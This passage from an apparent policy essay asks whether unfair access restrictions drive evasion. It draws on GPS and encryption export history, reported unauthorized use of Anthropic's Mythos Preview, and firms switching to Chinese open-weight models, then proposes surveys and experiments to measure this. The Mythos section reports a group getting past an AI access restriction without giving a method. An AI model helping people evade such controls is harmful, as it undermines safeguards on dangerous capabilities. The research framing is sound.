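According to the first study, American businesses were largely satisfied with how the government ran GPS, although they worried about future policy. Some sold corrections, so the restriction helped their business. Surveyors or sailors may have been more resentful, but what users did can be explained by the fact that GPS was useful and corrections were easy.

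President Clinton ended the degradation of the civilian GPS signal on May 1, 2000. The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) explained that the military could now deny the signal in one region without affecting users elsewhere. Pilots still needed the aviation network. Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) noted that the improved signal was not good enough for some landings in poor visibility, and that the network would also warn pilots about faulty signals. Some of the demand for corrections was therefore not caused by the restriction.

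Foreign governments had more reason to object, because another country's military controlled a signal their aircraft and ships increasingly depended on. The National Research Council had hoped that ending the degradation would look like a "good faith gesture" and might forestall rival systems. Europe still built its own system, Galileo. The European Space Agency's *Why Europe needs Galileo* calls independence "the chief reason" for building it.

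Times Higher Education's *Commission warning 'rings alarm bell' for consequences of Galileo failure* (2002) reports that, almost two years after the degradation ended, the European Commission still warned that the United States might cut off civilian users in a crisis. In its case for Galileo, the Commission also promised 100,000 jobs and a market worth about €10 billion a year.

The United States stopped degrading civilian GPS signals in 2000, which should have weakened support for Galileo if unequal accuracy had been Europe's main complaint. But the United States could still have restored the degradation, and it didn't decide to buy satellites without the feature until 2007, according to the US government's *Selective Availability*. Europe's objection to American control was probably sincere and probably mattered, but Europe also hoped for jobs and contracts, so it is hard to judge how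 much the objection mattered.

### Encryption exports in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys. In the mid-1990s, American companies could sell encryption of any strength at home but could generally export only products with 40-bit keys.

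The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) identified two aims behind the controls. The government wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption, which made foreign messages harder for its intelligence agencies to read, and to monitor and influence what companies developed. Senior officials accepted that their position would weaken in the long run. Foreign substitutes therefore didn't prove that the controls had failed, since the controls might still have delayed the spread of encryption. A developer that withholds an AI model should state how long a delay it hopes for, because otherwise nobody will be able to tell whether the restriction worked.

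The export controls had many of the features that people call unfair. Banks and American-controlled firms could usually get licences for stronger products when other foreign customers could not. The State Department could take as long as it needed to decide on a licence application and could refuse it on very general grounds, and no court could review the decision.

The number of foreign substitutes for American encryption products grew. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 foreign products from 35 countries, up from 656 from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used strong encryption, and foreign products were on average as good as American ones.

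One of the companies they described was Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994. It entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. It soon had half of the European market, although encryption accounted for at most a tenth of its revenue. German banks had reason to want better protection for their customers' money whether or not they resented American export policy.

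Foreign sellers' advertisements mostly made the same practical appeal, suggesting that American products came with red tape and might be weak. A US government advisory group quoted by Hoffman and colleagues said that foreign customers also often heard from local security companies, and even from their own governments, that all American encryption had a back door for the US government. This claim appealed to distrust, but a bank that believed it would also consider the American product less useful.

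The number of foreign products is weak evidence that the controls caused the growth. The internet was expanding quickly, which increased demand for encryption everywhere. The researchers also found some products by searching harder. Part of their funding came from Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls.

Resentment was more visible in American politics. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes years of objections from companies and privacy groups, bills in Congress to loosen the rules, and lawsuits arguing that the rules violated free speech. Courts reached different conclusions, but in May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled against the regulations. By January 2000, companies could export encryption of any key length to most customers after a technical review, except in seven countries that the United States accused of supporting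 terrorism.

This fits the earlier estimate that unfairness reduces political support more than it reduces compliance. But many of the objectors also had money at stake. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* records American companies' complaint that the controls reduced their market share and helped foreign competitors.

A change to US encryption export controls in late 1996 affected both procedure and outcome. The president moved commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which normally had to decide within 120 days and give specific grounds for a refusal. The government loosened some of the limits at the same time, though it kept many of the old conditions, so a fall in complaints would not have shown whether exporters liked the new procedure or the looser limits.

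### Mythos Preview and Chinese open-weight models

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that the online group that got into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced was still using it regularly two weeks later. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the group had not used it for cyberattacks, and mentioned no complaint about how Anthropic had chosen its partners. The timing also makes resentment an unlikely motive, since few people could have applied for access and been refused by that first day. The incident shows that the group got past the restriction, but it is no evidence that unfairness led them to do so.

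Substitution is far more common. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another congressional committee reported that American companies were increasingly adopting Chinese open-weight models because these were "inexpensive, customizable, and competitive". The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among the companies' uses for these models.

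American developers sell models that do all of these tasks, so most of this substitution is probably not a response to withholding. When a company downloads a Chinese model, that doesn't necessarily mean American restrictions are failing.

The companies' stated reasons are imperfect evidence, because a company under investigation has an incentive to give unremarkable ones. But Airbnb's chief executive had called Alibaba's Qwen model "fast and cheap" before the investigation began, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). The committees may also not have looked hard for other motives. In a July letter quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairmen had already listed capability, cost and customisation as the likely reasons.

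Another of the committees' findings matters more to applicants who were refused Mythos. In September 2026, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only five months earlier. For that kind of work, the value of the substitute, *H* in the first section's inequality, had risen almost to *G*. If refused applicants switched models that autumn, Zhipu's release would be a simpler explanation than a grievance about Glasswing.

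### What to measure

A developer that wants to know whether unfairness is weakening its restriction should measure at least twice before changing anything, perhaps three months and one month ahead, and again one, three and twelve months afterward. A single earlier measurement can't show whether a trend had already begun. In England, for example, people were already following lockdown guidelines less before the news about Dominic Cummings.

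The developer should measure people inside and outside the programme separately.

| Measure | People with access | People without access |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Whether they think the access rules should stay | The same question, with refused applicants separate from people who never applied |
| Trust | Whether they would report their own security lapse to the developer | Whether they would report a jailbreak to the developer |
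| Applications | Renewals and requests for a higher tier | New applications, by industry and size of organisation |
| Appeals | Complaints about blocked requests | Share of refusals that people appeal, and share reversed |
| Rule-breaking | Failed audits and shared accounts | Confirmed violations per 1,000 refused applicants |
| Moves to substitutes | Share of security work they do with other models | Which tools refused applicants use three months later |

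Several of these numbers are easy to misread. Appeals may rise because more people feel wronged, or because more people believe an appeal will work. Applications may fall because potential applicants have given up on the developer, or because its public model now does what they need. The developer should therefore ask a sample of people why they did not apply or appeal.

Better monitoring can make rule-breaking seem to increase when it has decreased. Suppose 10% of refused applicants break the rules and the developer detects 30% of them, and so records violations by 3%. A year later, after a change in the process, only 8% break the rules, but the developer now detects half of them and records 4%. To avoid this error, the developer can keep running its old checks alongside the new ones and compare only what the old checks find. Here, the rate found by the old checks would fall from 3% to 2.4%.

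Refused applicants may not admit to evasion if they think the answer could count against them. An independent survey organisation should question them and keep the answers from the developer. It can also protect individuals by asking each of them to toss a coin in private, say "yes" if it lands heads, and answer honestly if it lands tails. Nobody can then tell what a particular "yes" means. If *y* is the share who say yes, the estimated share who evaded is

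2*y* − 1.

If 54% say yes, about 8% evaded. But the coin adds a lot of noise. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, compared with less than 2 if everyone had told the truth. The method suits a large annual survey but not monthly checks.

### Which patterns point to unfairness

News of favouritism can help test whether resentment causes evasion, as long as the news doesn't change anyone's access. Suppose a newspaper reveals that a developer gave an unqualified business partner access to the model. The hospital engineer's need for the model, her alternatives and her chance of being caught stay the same. If evasion then rises among people who heard the news but not among similar people who didn't, resentment is a plausible cause.

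People inside the programme provide another test, because they already have the capability. If they guard their accounts less carefully or stop reporting problems after such news, the cause can't be unmet demand. It might be something else, such as a price rise or a change in how the developer uses their data, so the developer should record those changes too.

| Pattern | Most likely explanation |
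|---|---|
| Trust and compliance both fall after news of favouritism, although access, monitoring and substitutes stay the same | Unfairness |
| Trust and political support fall, but compliance doesn't | Unfairness that affects politics more than conduct |
| Evasion is concentrated among people with urgent work, whatever they think of the process | Loss of the capability |
| Evasion falls when monitoring improves, but not when the process becomes fairer | Weak deterrence |
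| People leave soon after a better or cheaper model appears | Available substitutes |

These patterns can overlap. An engineer with urgent work may also be the person most offended by favouritism, and customers who have been resentful for months may leave when a new substitute appears. Random assignment would help separate the causes. For example, a developer could send detailed reasons to a random half of the people it refuses and its standard message to the rest. If evasion fell from 10% to 7% in the first group and from 10% to 9% in the second, the detailed reasons would account for about 2 points of the first group's 3-point fall, and something that affected both groups would account for the other point.

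### The missing experiment

Monitoring can detect a problem with one programme, but it can't easily show which feature people object to. Existing AI polls can't show this either. An experiment could do so by varying four features of an invented restriction while keeping each participant's access the same.

| Feature | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Decider | The developer | An independent panel |
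| Allocation rule | A list chosen in private | Published criteria, then a lottery |
| Insider exemption | All of the developer's staff can use the full model | Only staff who test safeguards can use it, and outsiders audit them |
| Appeal | None | A different reviewer reconsiders the case and confirms the refusal |

The four features make 16 combinations. Each participant would read one, chosen at random, and learn that her application had failed. The danger, the available substitutes and the penalty for breaking the rules would be the same in every version. She would then say whether she supported keeping the restriction, how much she trusted the decider, and what she would do next.

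The appeal has to fail because a pending one would give participants some hope of getting access. Support could then increase because of that hope instead of a fairer procedure. For the same reason, participants should read about the lottery only after they know they have lost.

A second group of participants could read the same 16 versions but be told they had been accepted. Comparing the two groups would show whether procedure matters more to people who lose, as Brockner and Wiesenfeld argued.

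### How many participants the experiment needs

Suppose 60% of participants support the restriction under one version of a feature, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 55% under the other. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. They also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the two levels of support, the number needed in each group is

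*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The first term is about 7.85, the bracket is 0.24 + 0.2475 = 0.4875, and the squared difference is 0.0025. The result is about 1,530 people per group, or 3,060 in total.

One experiment with 3,060 people can test all four features, whereas four separate experiments would need about 12,240. Half of the participants read that the developer decided, and half read that a panel did. Separate half-and-half splits of the same participants test the allocation rule, the exemption and the appeal.

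If the researchers test four features at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the risk of at least one false positive is about 19%. They can bring this back to about 5% by testing each feature at the 1.25% level, but they would then need a larger sample of about 2,175 people per group, or 4,350 in total.

Testing whether two features influence each other takes more people, for example whether an insider exemption does more damage when the developer is also the decider. Detecting a 5-point difference between the exemption's effects under the two deciders would take about four times the original sample, or 12,240 people. Detecting a 2.5-point difference would take nearly 49,000. A first study should probably concentrate on the four separate effects.

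The researchers should recruit security and biology professionals as a separate sample, because members of the public would have to imagine needing the model. Professionals are harder to find, and with 500 of them, 250 in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a fall of about 12 points or more.

### Measuring behaviour as well as opinions

A fall in support for a restriction wouldn't show that more people would break it. Suppose 60% of refused applicants support the restriction, and 8% of supporters and 13% of opponents evade it. Overall, 10% evade it, and nearly half of them are supporters. If support falls to 55% and the people who change their minds evade at the same rate as other opponents, evasion rises only to 10.25%. An experiment large enough to detect the drop in support would have almost no chance of detecting the rise in evasion.

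Because people still fear the model, an insider exemption might also leave their support unchanged but make them less careful about a rule that the developer's own staff don't have to follow. The experiment should therefore give participants a real opportunity to break a rule, and link each participant's behavior to their answers.

Participants could earn money by solving harmless puzzles with an AI assistant. They would first apply to use its best function. All of them would be refused, but the process would vary as shown in the table. The function would still work, but using it would break the rules and carry the same small risk of a fine for everyone. Participants would also be allowed to use a slower tool instead. The researchers would record who used the forbidden function, who chose the slower tool and who quit, then explain the experiment to everyone afterwards.

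Puzzles with small payments don't closely reproduce the pressure on a hospital under attack, so a developer should also run a trial with real applicants. It could randomly vary the explanation applicants receive or the order in which it reviews appeals, without randomizing access to dangerous capabilities. The earlier estimate was that an unfair process might raise evasion from 10% to between 12% and 14%. Detecting a rise to 14% would take about 1,030 refused applicants per group, and detecting a rise to 12% would take about 3,840.

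A programme that refused 3,000 organisations could put 1,500 in each group and reliably detect a rise of just over 3 percentage points. Detecting a 2-point rise would require about 7,700 refused organisations in total, so several developers might have to run the same trial and pool their results.
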